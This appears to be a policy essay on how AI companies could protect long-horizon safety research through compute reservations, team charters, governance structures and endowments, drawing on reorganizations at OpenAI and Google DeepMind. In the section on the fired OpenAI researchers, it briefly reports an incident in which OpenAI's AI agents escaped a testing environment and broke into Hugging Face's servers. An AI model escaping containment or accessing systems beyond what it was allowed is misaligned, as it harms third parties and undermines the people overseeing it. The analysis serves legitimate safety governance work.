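| Question | Weak term | Stronger term |
|---|---|---|
| Share of what? | 20% of compute secured to date | 4% of all research and development compute in each quarter, including rented chips |
| For what work? | Safety | One named program, excluding monitoring and release testing |
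| Over what period? | Over the next four years | Every quarter for five years |
| On top of what? | Not stated | The program keeps its existing staff, model access and right to request extra chips |
| Who goes short when chips are scarce? | Management decides | The program loses no larger a percentage than the team training the next model |
| Do unused amounts carry over? | Not stated | Yes, for two quarters, up to one quarter's allocation |
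| Who may suspend it? | The head of research | Only the board, for a listed emergency, for up to 30 days |
| Who reports on it? | The company, when it chooses | An outside auditor, every quarter |
| What follows a breach? | Not stated | Public notice, and repayment with 25% extra within two quarters |

When a company's compute is growing, reserving a small share of each year's total can provide more than reserving a large share of today's. In the earlier example, 4% of the company's compute each year comes to 160 units over four years, twice the 80 units from a fixed 20 a year. But the team would start with only 4 units, so a program whose early experiments use a lot of compute might need a minimum for the first two years. Money reserved for the team should rise with AI researchers' pay rather than with consumer prices.

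The rule for shortages matters most, because managers will want the chips back then. It helps to decide in advance whether customers or capability research will give up compute instead. In Gan's model, taking compute from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive, while taking it from capability research delays them and gives safety researchers more time. A company may prefer either, but if it doesn't choose in advance, safety researchers will have to defend their compute again in every shortage.

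Unused chip time can't be stored the way money can, so the company has to lend the unused hours to another team and owe the program the same amount of computing later. Lending the hours also addresses the complaint about waste, since the chips stay in use. The limit of one quarter's allocation keeps the program from building up a claim too large for the company to honor.

If the board suspends the reservation and takes 30 days of compute for an emergency, such as a serious security breach, it should likewise return that compute within the next two quarters. Otherwise, each emergency would permanently reduce the compute available for safety research.

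The auditor's report should give the hours promised, requested, refused and delivered. In the Superalignment case, outsiders would have learned more from a log of refused requests than from any statement about the company's commitment to safety. The report should go to the program's researchers as well as the board, because the researchers will be the first to notice if it is wrong.

Staff also need to be free to disclose a shortfall in the compute reserved for them. Kahn reported that the sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their equity, and that OpenAI's exit agreements let the company take back equity from former employees who criticized it. Altman said OpenAI had never used that provision and was changing the paperwork. The terms of a reservation should allow current and former staff to disclose a shortfall without losing pay or equity.

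The reservation should also name who gets the compute if the company dissolves the team. OpenAI dedicated its 20% of compute to a problem it expected many teams to work on, so after disbanding the team it could say the work was continuing elsewhere. If the compute is assigned to a named program with a named leader, a company that closes the team has to appoint a successor or announce it is ending the reservation.

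## Keeping a research team together through a reorganization

Reserved compute does little good once the company has broken up the team that was going to use it. OpenAI has reorganized its safety work several more times since it disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024, and Google moved about 90 safety staff in 2026. The companies changed whom people worked with and reported to, and in some cases what they could see or were supposed to do. Journalists covering these changes did not report budget cuts.

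| Date | Change | People | Access to models | Mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | OpenAI disbands AGI Readiness | Leader resigns, members join other teams | No reported change | Divided among other teams |
| Early 2026 | OpenAI disbands Mission Alignment | Leader gets a new role, members join other teams | No reported change | No longer has its own team |
| July 2026 | OpenAI puts safety and research under one executive | Head of safety systems leaves | No reported change | No reported change |
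| July 2026 | OpenAI divides Preparedness work by subject | No reported job losses | No reported change | OpenAI denies that the team is gone |
| September 2026 | Google moves its responsibility team to global affairs | Managers refuse some requests to stay behind | Staff expect to see less | Same work, now in the unit that lobbies |

### OpenAI's reorganizations

The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on how prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. When the team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned, OpenAI moved its economic researchers under a new chief economist and spread the other members among existing teams. Brundage worked on handing some projects to Joshua Achiam, who was building the new Mission Alignment team.

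OpenAI's Mission Alignment team lasted less than a year and a half. OpenAI transferred its seven employees and made Josh Achiam "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Any project that had come from AGI Readiness then needed a third team. Mission Alignment mainly explained OpenAI's mission to staff and the public, though it was also responsible for keeping internal operations consistent with that mission, according to Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist after disbanding its mission alignment*.

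In July 2026, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over as interim head. In *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, Stan (2026) counted this as the second time in under two years that the company had put its safety organization under a research leader.

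OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. An OpenAI spokesperson replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, notes that both accounts describe the same arrangement, in which senior staff within existing teams are responsible for separate subjects.

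The disagreement is therefore about whether people who study different risks in different groups are still a team if they share a boss. Constantin worries that no single team now considers all the risks together. To judge that, an outsider would need to know whether anyone below Jain works across all of them, and OpenAI's reply doesn't make this clear.

### Google's responsibility team

In April 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, moved Google Research's Responsible AI teams to DeepMind. He told employees in *Building for our AI future* that the teams would be closer to the people developing the models. In August 2026, Google announced that DeepMind's responsibility team would join global affairs, which runs lobbying and public policy. *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (DIGITIMES, 2026) dates the wider reorganization to early September. Pichai's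 reason for the first move is an argument against the second, which moved safety staff away from model developers, though the two moves may not have involved the same people.

DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and studies chatbots' psychological effects on users. Staff told managers that moving the team out of DeepMind would weaken their independence and limit their view of what the teams building Gemini were doing, according to *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team into the unit that runs* (Drecksler, 2026). Some asked to join research groups that were staying in DeepMind, but managers turned them down. Google said that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across its models and products.

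Google has a reasonable argument for putting this kind of work under global affairs, whose head doesn't have to ship the next Gemini model and may find it easier to object to a release than a DeepMind manager would. But a unit that argues Google's case to governments has its own reasons to dislike a bad test result. Its record with this kind of work is also discouraging. Global affairs housed the Responsible Innovation team, Google's main internal AI ethics watchdog, which lost its leader and was restructured in early 2024, according to OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. A spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form, but gave no details.

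The team's access to models in development will probably matter more than the lobbying. In July, DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, Helen King, said Google would not launch a model that reached a critical level of capability without suitable safeguards. She cited evaluations throughout development as evidence that no model had reached that level, according to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026). That assurance depends on how well evaluators can examine models during development. Anyone judging the move should ask whether the team now receives test versions later, or with less information about their training.

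### Assessing models is different from long-horizon research

None of these teams existed mainly to do long-horizon technical research, although the groups in the July merger did some alignment work. The cases are therefore better evidence of how often companies reorganize safety staff than of how a reorganization affects work on a five-year research question. Superalignment and Meta's FAIR are closer comparisons.

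An assessment team gets new work with every model. Managers who want to launch a model need the test results, so the testing tends to continue even if the team is disbanded. They can also divide the testing by subject, with one group testing a model's knowledge of biology and another testing its hacking ability. The company may then lose its overall view of the risks, and perhaps the one group with enough standing to oppose a launch.

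Nobody is waiting for a long-horizon team's next result. If a company splits eight people who share one question among four product teams, each pair gets a manager with other targets and work on the question stops, even though nobody loses a job. The absence of layoffs is fairly reassuring about an assessment team, but it is almost no evidence that a research team's work will continue.

### Separate teams and embedded researchers

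A separate team can choose its own questions, hire people suited to them and promote members for progress on them. Its manager also has a personal reason to defend it. But an executive can easily end a team of seven by giving its members new managers. A separate team may also lack access to new models or, like the researchers who built the Alto at Xerox, have no one to use its findings.

Researchers embedded in model development hear about training decisions while there is still time to change them. They can study a model before its release, and the people who build models come to rely on them. The July merger at OpenAI could help in the same way, since an executive in charge of both research and safety can change a training plan that a separate safety chief could only object to. But that executive is also responsible for research progress, so there may be no equally senior person whose only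 job is safety.

Release deadlines are the main danger for embedded researchers. Suppose a company releases three models a year and each release takes six weeks of every researcher's time. An eight-person team then loses 18 weeks a year, and its five-year program takes about 7.6 years. If only two members help with each release, the team loses about 9% of its time and finishes in about 5.5 years. The company then has to find other people for the remaining release work, which it may resist, but it can at least see how much labor that work takes.

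For long-horizon work, a separate team that lends out a couple of members at a time seems better. It keeps its own manager and agenda, and the members on loan bring back knowledge of the newest models. Assessment teams need to be closer to development, because a late assessment can't influence a launch. For both kinds of team, the company should put model access in writing so that it doesn't depend on the organization chart. A guaranteed right to test each Gemini model from a stated point in training would address much of the Google staff's objection, even with the team in global affairs.

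### A charter, a sponsor and a successor

A charter is a short document recording what a team is for and who may change that. For a long-horizon team, it should contain the research question, the leader's name, the number of positions, the models the team may use and the most time managers can ask it to spend on releases. It should be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the team has ended. OpenAI created Mission Alignment to promote a mission that every employee was supposed to serve, so when it broke up the team, no particular task was obviously left undone. If Preparedness had had a public charter, people could have based their argument about it in August on facts.

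The charter should also require any executive who changes it to give written reasons and keep the old version on file. This makes it harder to end a program gradually without anyone admitting to the decision, although a determined chief executive can still cancel the charter because it is an internal document.

Teams are vulnerable when they lose a leader or a senior ally. Leaders left around the time of the changes to AGI Readiness, OpenAI's safety systems and Google's Responsible Innovation team. It is hard to tell whether the departures caused the changes or the changes caused the departures, and a team that survived its leader's departure would rarely make the news. Demis Hassabis moved from chief executive of DeepMind to chairman a few weeks before the responsibility team's move, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). No public evidence shows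 that this led to the team's move, but three engineers quoted in Fortune's *How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) said that losing Hassabis as chief executive, with no replacement, meant that the rest of Google was partly absorbing the lab.

A sponsor is an executive who will defend the team when others divide up money, posts and chips. If a sponsor has a 20% chance of leaving in any year, the chance of keeping that person for five years is about 33%. Suppose the company also names a successor, who is equally likely to leave, and fills any vacancy within the year. The team then has no sponsor only if both leave in the same year, and the chance of avoiding that for five years is about 82%.

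That calculation assumes that executives leave independently, but they often don't. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and several colleagues were leaving to start a company when Hassabis changed jobs. OpenAI's chief technology officer and two senior researchers announced their departures on the same day in 2024 that Altman announced Achiam's new team. The sponsor and the successor should therefore come from different parts of the company. The team's leader also needs a deputy who already knows the work and has agreed to take over.

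A long-horizon team should report to someone who has authority over model access and whose bonus doesn't depend on the next launch. Few executives fit that description. If the only candidate runs model development, the team needs a second person outside that chain who can hear disputes.

### Publication, notice and records

Researchers who can't publish have less reason to stay and little to show another sponsor if the company drops them. Brundage, who had helped write OpenAI's policies, considered some limits on publishing reasonable but left partly because the constraints had "become too much". In *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, Wilkins (2026) reported similar frustration among DeepMind employees in London over legally binding limits on what they could say.

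Companies have secrets worth keeping, including unpublished training methods and working attacks on their models. A workable rule might give the company 30 days to object to a paper on listed grounds, such as security or personal data, and let the authors publish if it doesn't. The list should not include embarrassment. Someone outside the product teams should settle disputes, and the company should have to identify the passage it objects to so that the authors can remove it and publish the rest.

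Teams should also ask for notice, perhaps 90 days, before a change of manager, mandate or membership. They could use the time to argue against the plan, finish experiments that need the current setup, and find positions for people who don't want to move. As managers will point out, 90 days of uncertainty also gives competitors time to recruit the best people, so the notice should come with a guarantee that salaries, compute and access will stay the same until the change takes effect. Notice without a right to transfer would have been less useful to the Google staff who asked to stay in DeepMind.

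Good records can save the research when the team breaks up, and turnover makes them necessary even without a reorganization. By late 2024, only five of the 29 OpenAI authors on four papers that Brundage co-wrote in 2019 and 2020 were still at the company. The team should keep code that runs, data, the exact versions of the models it studied, and a log that includes failed experiments and the reasons for dropping each idea. Once a year, someone from another team could try to reproduce an important result from the records alone. If that takes more than two weeks, the team should improve the records.

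Good records also make a team cheaper to close. In the earlier example, closing a team for a year saved $4 million and rebuilding it cost $10 million, so closure paid off only if the chance of wanting the team back was below 40%. If good records cut the rebuilding cost to $5 million, closure pays off at any chance below 80%. A team should keep good records anyway, because neglecting them to protect jobs would put the research at risk.

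### Departures and dismissals

Some researchers leave for reasons that no charter would address. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every leading developer to underinvest in safety and that the public can't see what happens inside them. Benton wanted to show that independent checks were possible. *Why I left Google DeepMind* describes a researcher's objections to Google's contracts with US immigration authorities. A program loses knowledge when such researchers leave, even if they continue related work elsewhere, as Benton did.

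The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, is harder to assess. The Wall Street Journal first reported it on October 1, 2026, writing that OpenAI accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. On October 8 the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups denying that they had mishandled anything, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

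OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said that OpenAI's complaint was about how Korbak had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to the letter, Balesni worked with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor and took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*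 (Chan, 2026) reports both accounts and notes that OpenAI did not elaborate on its reasons.

Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. A company may fairly dismiss people who leak secrets, and it may disagree with a researcher about what counts as sensitive. But OpenAI has not identified the information or the rule, so nobody outside can check its account either. The researchers also fear that OpenAI's communication about the firings has made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. If so, the damage extends to programs unrelated to the dispute, because staff who don't know what got their colleagues fired will share less than the rules allow.

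Before a team starts working with outsiders, it should get written rules on which organizations it may talk to, what it may share without asking, and who must answer a request within, say, two working days. Before dismissing a safety researcher for sharing information, the company could have someone outside the researcher's management chain review the evidence. This would also protect the company, which could cite the review without publishing the confidential information.

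### Paying risk evaluators in cash

AI companies pay nearly all their staff partly in shares, including the people who judge whether a model is safe to release. *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* argues that this is an extreme conflict of interest, because the shares would probably fall if the company stopped building and releasing models. Suppose an evaluator holds $2 million in shares and expects a delayed launch to reduce their value by 5%. Recommending the delay would cost that evaluator $100,000, while one who received the same pay in cash would lose nothing.

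One reader replied that the change looks easy to make, so it would be revealing if companies didn't make it. But a young company may be short of cash, and candidates who expect the shares to soar will want them. Owning shares also gives people some reason for caution, because they lose money if a released model causes a disaster, but only about harm that would affect the share price. An evaluator paid in cash still needs the job and has to work with colleagues whose shares would fall. The reform is sensible for people with a say over launches, but it doesn't make them independent.

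Long-horizon researchers seldom decide on launches, so owning shares usually gives them a weaker conflict of interest. For them, shares matter more as a reason to stay, because employees typically receive them over several years. Deferred cash can do the same. A company might set aside $150,000 a year for each researcher and pay it out after three years. If the company closes the team or changes the team's mandate, it should immediately pay out whatever has built up. Otherwise, breaking up a ten-person team after two years could save the company as much as $3 million in forfeited pay if the members then quit.

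## Using company law and governance to bind later managers

A company's certificate of incorporation is harder for a chief executive to change than a research team's charter, because the board and usually the shareholders have to approve an amendment. Anthropic and OpenAI have both used company law to limit what later managers and investors can do. But these limits mostly concern who chooses the directors and what they must consider, and affect a research budget only indirectly.

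### What a public benefit corporation must do

A public benefit corporation is a company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both public benefit corporations. Anthropic states in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for its share offering, that it must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

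Delaware, where both companies are incorporated, gives directors a lot of room in striking that balance. Under section 365 of its corporation law, a decision is acceptable if the directors were informed, had no personal stake in it, and at least some people of sound judgment would approve it. Under the same section, directors owe no duty to members of the public because of the public purpose.

Only shareholders can sue over the balance. Section 367 requires them to own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed on a stock exchange, either 2% or $2 million in shares, whichever is less. While Anthropic was private, 2% of it was worth billions of dollars. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) gives a closing price of $88.91 for November 20, the day after trading began. At that price, about 22,500 shares would be enough. The listing made it much easier to sue, but it did not improve a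 shareholder's chances of winning.

Suppose a shareholder sues because the company has cut a $10 million alignment program. The company would reply that its directors approved the overall budget after hearing about the risks, and that the money went to safeguards for the next model. To rule for the company, a judge would only have to find this explanation defensible. The directors may never have voted on the program, because boards usually approve totals and let managers divide the money.

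Weiss argues in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that directors of ordinary corporations already have most of the freedom that public benefit status is meant to give them. They can defend safety spending as good for the company's long-run value, and courts rarely second-guess them. If Weiss is right, the status slightly helps a manager who wants to keep a safety program but does little to stop one from cutting it. Anthropic concedes part of this in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which says that the legal form permits directors to balance public interests against profit but does not make them directly accountable to anyone except shareholders.

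Companies can also reword their purpose. Willison (2026) found that Anthropic's 2021 certificate included the phrase "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", which later versions omit. The change probably made no practical difference, and both the old and new wording are too broad to protect a particular program.

### Anthropic's trust and share classes

Anthropic added the Long-Term Benefit Trust because it thought public benefit status was not enough. The trust's members have no financial stake in the company and choose most of its directors. For the share offering, Anthropic combined the trust with a special share for its founders and a class of stock for employees.

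| Class | Holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and others | 49.9% of the general vote in all | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| F | One share, held by a company the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | One share, held by the trust | Elects and removes four of seven directors | No |
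| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The other three directors are elected by general vote, so the founders control those seats. According to Zinner, one of the trust's four seats requires extra approval. The trustees serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit, and they choose their own successors by majority vote. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that they must first notify the board's nominating committee, whose members include Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

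The founders' share is meant to keep its voting power even if their wealth changes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that the founders could give away 98% of their stock and still keep their majority. If most of them can't agree on a vote, the share follows the public's Class A votes. It lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven in the founders' company. The board then divides into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which slows a hostile takeover.

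The trust's majority on the board depends on the trustees filling its seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), notes that one of the trust's directors resigned in May and that the seat was still empty in early October. That left three directors on each side, and the certificate then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties. For about five months, the trust could have outvoted management only if one of the other three directors had voted with it.

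### How the trust can be overruled

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) called the trust "a kind of modest experiment" and described Anthropic's failsafe, which let a large enough majority of shareholders amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The required majority was to grow as the technology became more powerful.

This failsafe drew the main early criticism. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. The same critic later obtained the company's certificate from the state and found the voting thresholds, but AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* maintained that the earlier concerns all still stood in some form. By October 2026, loops could find no provision in the certificate for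 overriding the trust without its consent, and inferred that any such power must be in the unpublished trust agreement.

Anthropic published that agreement with its October filing, as exhibit 99.1 or 99.2. Rijo (2026) identifies those two exhibits as the trust and founder agreements in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had described the employees' stock as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. Employees lose the stock if they join a rival.

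Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, but their shares carry no general vote. Outside investors therefore now have much less chance of defeating the trust, while insiders have more. This shift helps a research program if the founders want to keep it, but it also makes the program depend on them.

### OpenAI's Foundation and safety committee

OpenAI turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, under the control of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the Foundation owns 26% of the business and, under an agreement with California's attorney general, can appoint and remove all its directors. On paper, the Foundation has more power than Anthropic's trust, which chooses four of seven directors.

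The agreement also lets the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee require changes to safety procedures and halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's own thresholds. In October 2025, Delaware's attorney general obtained a further condition that directors consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding safety and security issues. This is stricter than the usual balancing rule. It is debatable whether the condition covers a cut to a research team, since OpenAI could call the cut a staffing decision.

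Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company they oversee. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." OpenAI has partly addressed this overlap. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the commercial board as an observer without a vote. Christiano has spent much of his career on alignment research, so at least one Foundation director can judge a long-horizon program on its merits. Anthropic's four current trustees come from global health, national security, economics and physics, and none has a background in alignment research. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body."

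OpenAI's history shows how hard it can be to use a legal power. Its board had the right to fire Sam Altman and did so in November 2023, but he was back within days and most of the directors responsible left. An independent review later attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about safety, so the board was not acting to defend research.

### Who could stop a cut to safety research

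The people below have some legal power over the two companies, but hardly any of it would apply if managers at either one decided to close a long-horizon alignment team in the next budget round.

| Who | Relevant power | Could they stop the cut? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trust | Chooses four directors and advises the company | Only by persuading or replacing directors |
| Anthropic's employees | Vote on certain protections | No reported vote on research budgets |
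| Anthropic's public shareholders | Minority of the general vote, and a right to sue | Almost certainly not |
| OpenAI Foundation | Appoints and removes all directors | Only by persuading or replacing directors |
| OpenAI's safety committee | Changes safety procedures and halts releases | Perhaps, if a coming release depends on the research |
| California's and Delaware's attorneys general | Enforce the conditions OpenAI accepted in 2025 | Only if the cut breaks one of them |

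Anthropic's prospectus states that the trust and its trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy, as *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out. This is the closest Anthropic comes to an explicit answer on whether the trust can protect a research budget, which surely falls under management or strategy. Anthropic likewise describes the trust's job as selecting directors and advising the board and leadership. The board has a safety and risk committee, but it consists of directors and has no publicly reported right to protect a budget.

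OpenAI's committee has more leverage because it could refuse to approve a release until the company finished a particular study. That helps researchers whose work concerns the next model, but a team studying a danger that may appear in 2030 would have trouble showing that this year's release depends on its research.

There is a reasonable case for leaving budgets to managers. Trustees work part-time and know less about the research than the people running it. Weiss thinks this lack of information can make well-meaning outsiders worse than insiders at spotting safety problems. Kevin Frazier, a law professor quoted by Stokel-Walker, called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." Anthropic argues in its filing that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The founders and the trust together elect the whole board, so an impatient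 investor can't replace a chief executive who insists on funding slow research. But most of the cuts described earlier came from managers, and this design gives managers more freedom.

Weiss also worries that unusual structures will scare off the investors and talented people that responsible developers need. Anthropic's offering raised nearly $120 billion, including a private sale to suppliers, which is strong evidence against this for an already successful company. A start-up with one product and six months of cash would have less power to insist on an unusual structure.

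To protect research, a company could add a narrow clause to its existing governance arrangements. In early October, Anthropic's certificate required it to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. Anthropic could add to that list any decision to close a named research program, or to cut the program's staff or compute by more than a fifth in a year. Sixty days' notice would give the trustees time, before the team broke up, to question the directors they had chosen. If the clause required the trustees' consent, managers would lose some freedom to stop bad research, so it should cover only a few programs and expire when those programs' terms end.

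### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

DeepMind tried to get legal protection after it had already sold itself to Google in 2014. The London laboratory's founders spent years negotiating for more autonomy. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that their proposals included a legal structure of the kind nonprofits use. They argued that no single corporation should control AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build. In spring 2021, DeepMind's leaders told staff that Google had ended the talks.

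The founders had little to bargain with because DeepMind ran on Google's money and computers. In 2019, Google's parent company waived about £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt. Even a successful deal would have left DeepMind dependent on Google for both money and computers, unless the deal also guaranteed them for many years. Weiss similarly argues that companies supplying AI start-ups with capital and computing power can strongly influence directors they did not appoint.

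In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, and gave the combined group responsibility for its most important models. Google could therefore reorganize DeepMind's responsibility team in 2026 without asking anyone outside the company. Founders who want their laboratory to stay independent have to write that into the sale agreement, while the buyer still needs their signatures.

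### What a stock-market listing changes

Anthropic began trading on November 19, 2026. The best-known evidence on what happens to research after a listing is Shai Bernstein's *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015), which compares American companies that went public with others that filed to do so and then withdrew. Weaker companies might be more likely to withdraw, so Bernstein used Nasdaq movements just after each filing, because a falling market makes companies withdraw for reasons unrelated to the quality of their research.

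Going public reduced the quality of companies' own patents, measured by later citations, by about 40%, but did not significantly reduce their number. Skilled inventors left, and those who stayed produced less influential work. The companies also hired new inventors and bought more technology from outside. The damage was smaller where the chief executive also chaired the board and so had more protection from investors.

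That last result somewhat favors Anthropic's design, because Dario Amodei is chief executive, Daniela Amodei chairs the board, and they and the other founders can't lose the general vote. But other results may apply in full. Employees who can sell their shares have less reason to stay, and outsiders without access to the newest models can't replace the research that departing employees would have done.

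Other evidence is more encouraging. In *Financial Dependence and Innovation* (2017), Acharya and Xu found that listed companies produced more and better patents than similar private ones in industries that rely heavily on outside money, but not in industries that mostly fund themselves. AI developers belong to the first group. Both studies measure patents, though, and a company could produce more and better patents while its alignment research shrank.

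Anthropic has little immediate need to save money. Zinner reports that the company expects to keep about $117 billion from the offering and private sale, and that about $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments fall due in the twelve months after September 30. The outlook after that is less clear. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expected the company to spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience as it burned billions of dollars. But Mowshowitz considers it already profitable, with positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026.

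The founders' votes don't remove the incentive in Stein's model, because that incentive depends on how much managers care about today's share price. Each founder holds about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $21 billion at the November 20 price, though all seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. More important, the company will probably need to raise more money for computing power, and a higher share price makes raising it cheaper. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that technology companies with more than one share class beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Investors evidently tolerate founder control, but perhaps only because the strongest companies can demand it.

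Suppliers may put more pressure on budgets than shareholders do. Rijo found that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion of chip rent in notes instead of cash. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if they are issued while Anthropic is in breach of certain terms. These contracts bind later managers because an outside party can enforce them and failing to meet their terms costs money. If revenue falls short, a finance chief will meet these obligations before any promise to a research team.

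### Published goals and a record of changes

A company that won't accept a binding clause can still publish what it intends to do. Anthropic does this in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which has dated goals and a public archive. OpenAI's 20% pledge had no such record. Managers can abandon a published goal without breaking a contract, but they can't easily deny that it existed.

The roadmap's format suits research with early, measurable results much better than long-term research. Anthropic's goal of automating the search for ways around its safeguards had a result it could measure within a year, but a team working on a five-year question may have no result it can honestly promise by next October. Managers who get credit only for dated results will move people to work that produces them, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts. The managers also choose the goals and decide when they have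 met them.

For slow research, it makes more sense to publish the resources the company commits. An entry might list the research question, the team's leader, a commitment of eight researchers and 2% of research compute until December 2031, and the date of the next outside review. The company would report the actual figures twice a year and explain any shortfall. Managers could still cut the team, but employees, journalists and the trustees would know within six months.

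Such reports carry a little more legal weight if the company is publicly traded, because investors can sue over false statements that matter to the share price. A false head count is easier to challenge than a vague intention. But hardly any investor would value a company worth over a trillion dollars differently because of one $10 million program, so a shareholder suit is a weak threat unless the misstatement covers the company's safety work as a whole.

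### What state disclosure laws require

Three American states have passed laws requiring large AI developers to publish part of their safety practice, but only California's SB 53 has taken effect, in January 2026. It covers companies with over $500 million in annual revenue that train the models requiring the most computing power. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, report on new models when they release them, and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers and allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

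New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the act sets the same revenue threshold, also requires published frameworks, and shortens the incident-reporting deadline to 72 hours. A first violation can cost up to $1 million. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that an Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time and adds annual independent audits from 2028.

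These laws require companies to describe how they handle risk, but not to fund research. A developer could test every model, report every incident and pass its audit without employing anyone on a question that takes five years to answer. It could probably also close its last long-horizon team without having to report it, unless its framework had mentioned the team.

Developers can use that exception to bind themselves. SB 53 requires a company to publish material changes to its framework within 30 days, with reasons, and forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether the company is following the framework. If a company wrote a named research program into the framework, its managers would have to announce and explain the program's closure, and in Illinois an auditor might notice if they didn't. The penalty would apply only to hiding the cut, so a company that closed a $10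 million program and promptly published its reasons would owe nothing.

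## Endowing an independent institute

A company that publishes its promises still controls the money. A donor can put research funding outside company managers' control by giving an independent institute an endowment, which is invested capital whose returns pay for the institute's work. An AI company can't take that money back in a budget round, though the institute may still run short if its investments fall or its costs grow faster than they do.

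### What an endowment costs

The payout rate is the share of the endowment that an institute spends each year. For the fund to last, this rate must not exceed the real return, which is what the investments earn after inflation. If investments earn about 7% while prices rise 3%, the real return is about 4%, and an institute that spends more than that is using up its capital.

Suppose an institute employs 50 researchers at $1 million each a year, compute included. It needs $50 million a year in today's money, which requires a $1.25 billion endowment at a 4% payout. If it instead spent $62.5 million a year, or 5% of the initial endowment, the money would run out after about 41 years.

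A spend-down fund, which the donor means to use up by a set date, can be much smaller. The amount needed to pay $C$ at the end of each year for $T$ years, at a real return of $r$, is

$$F = C\,\frac{1-(1+r)^{-T}}{r}$$

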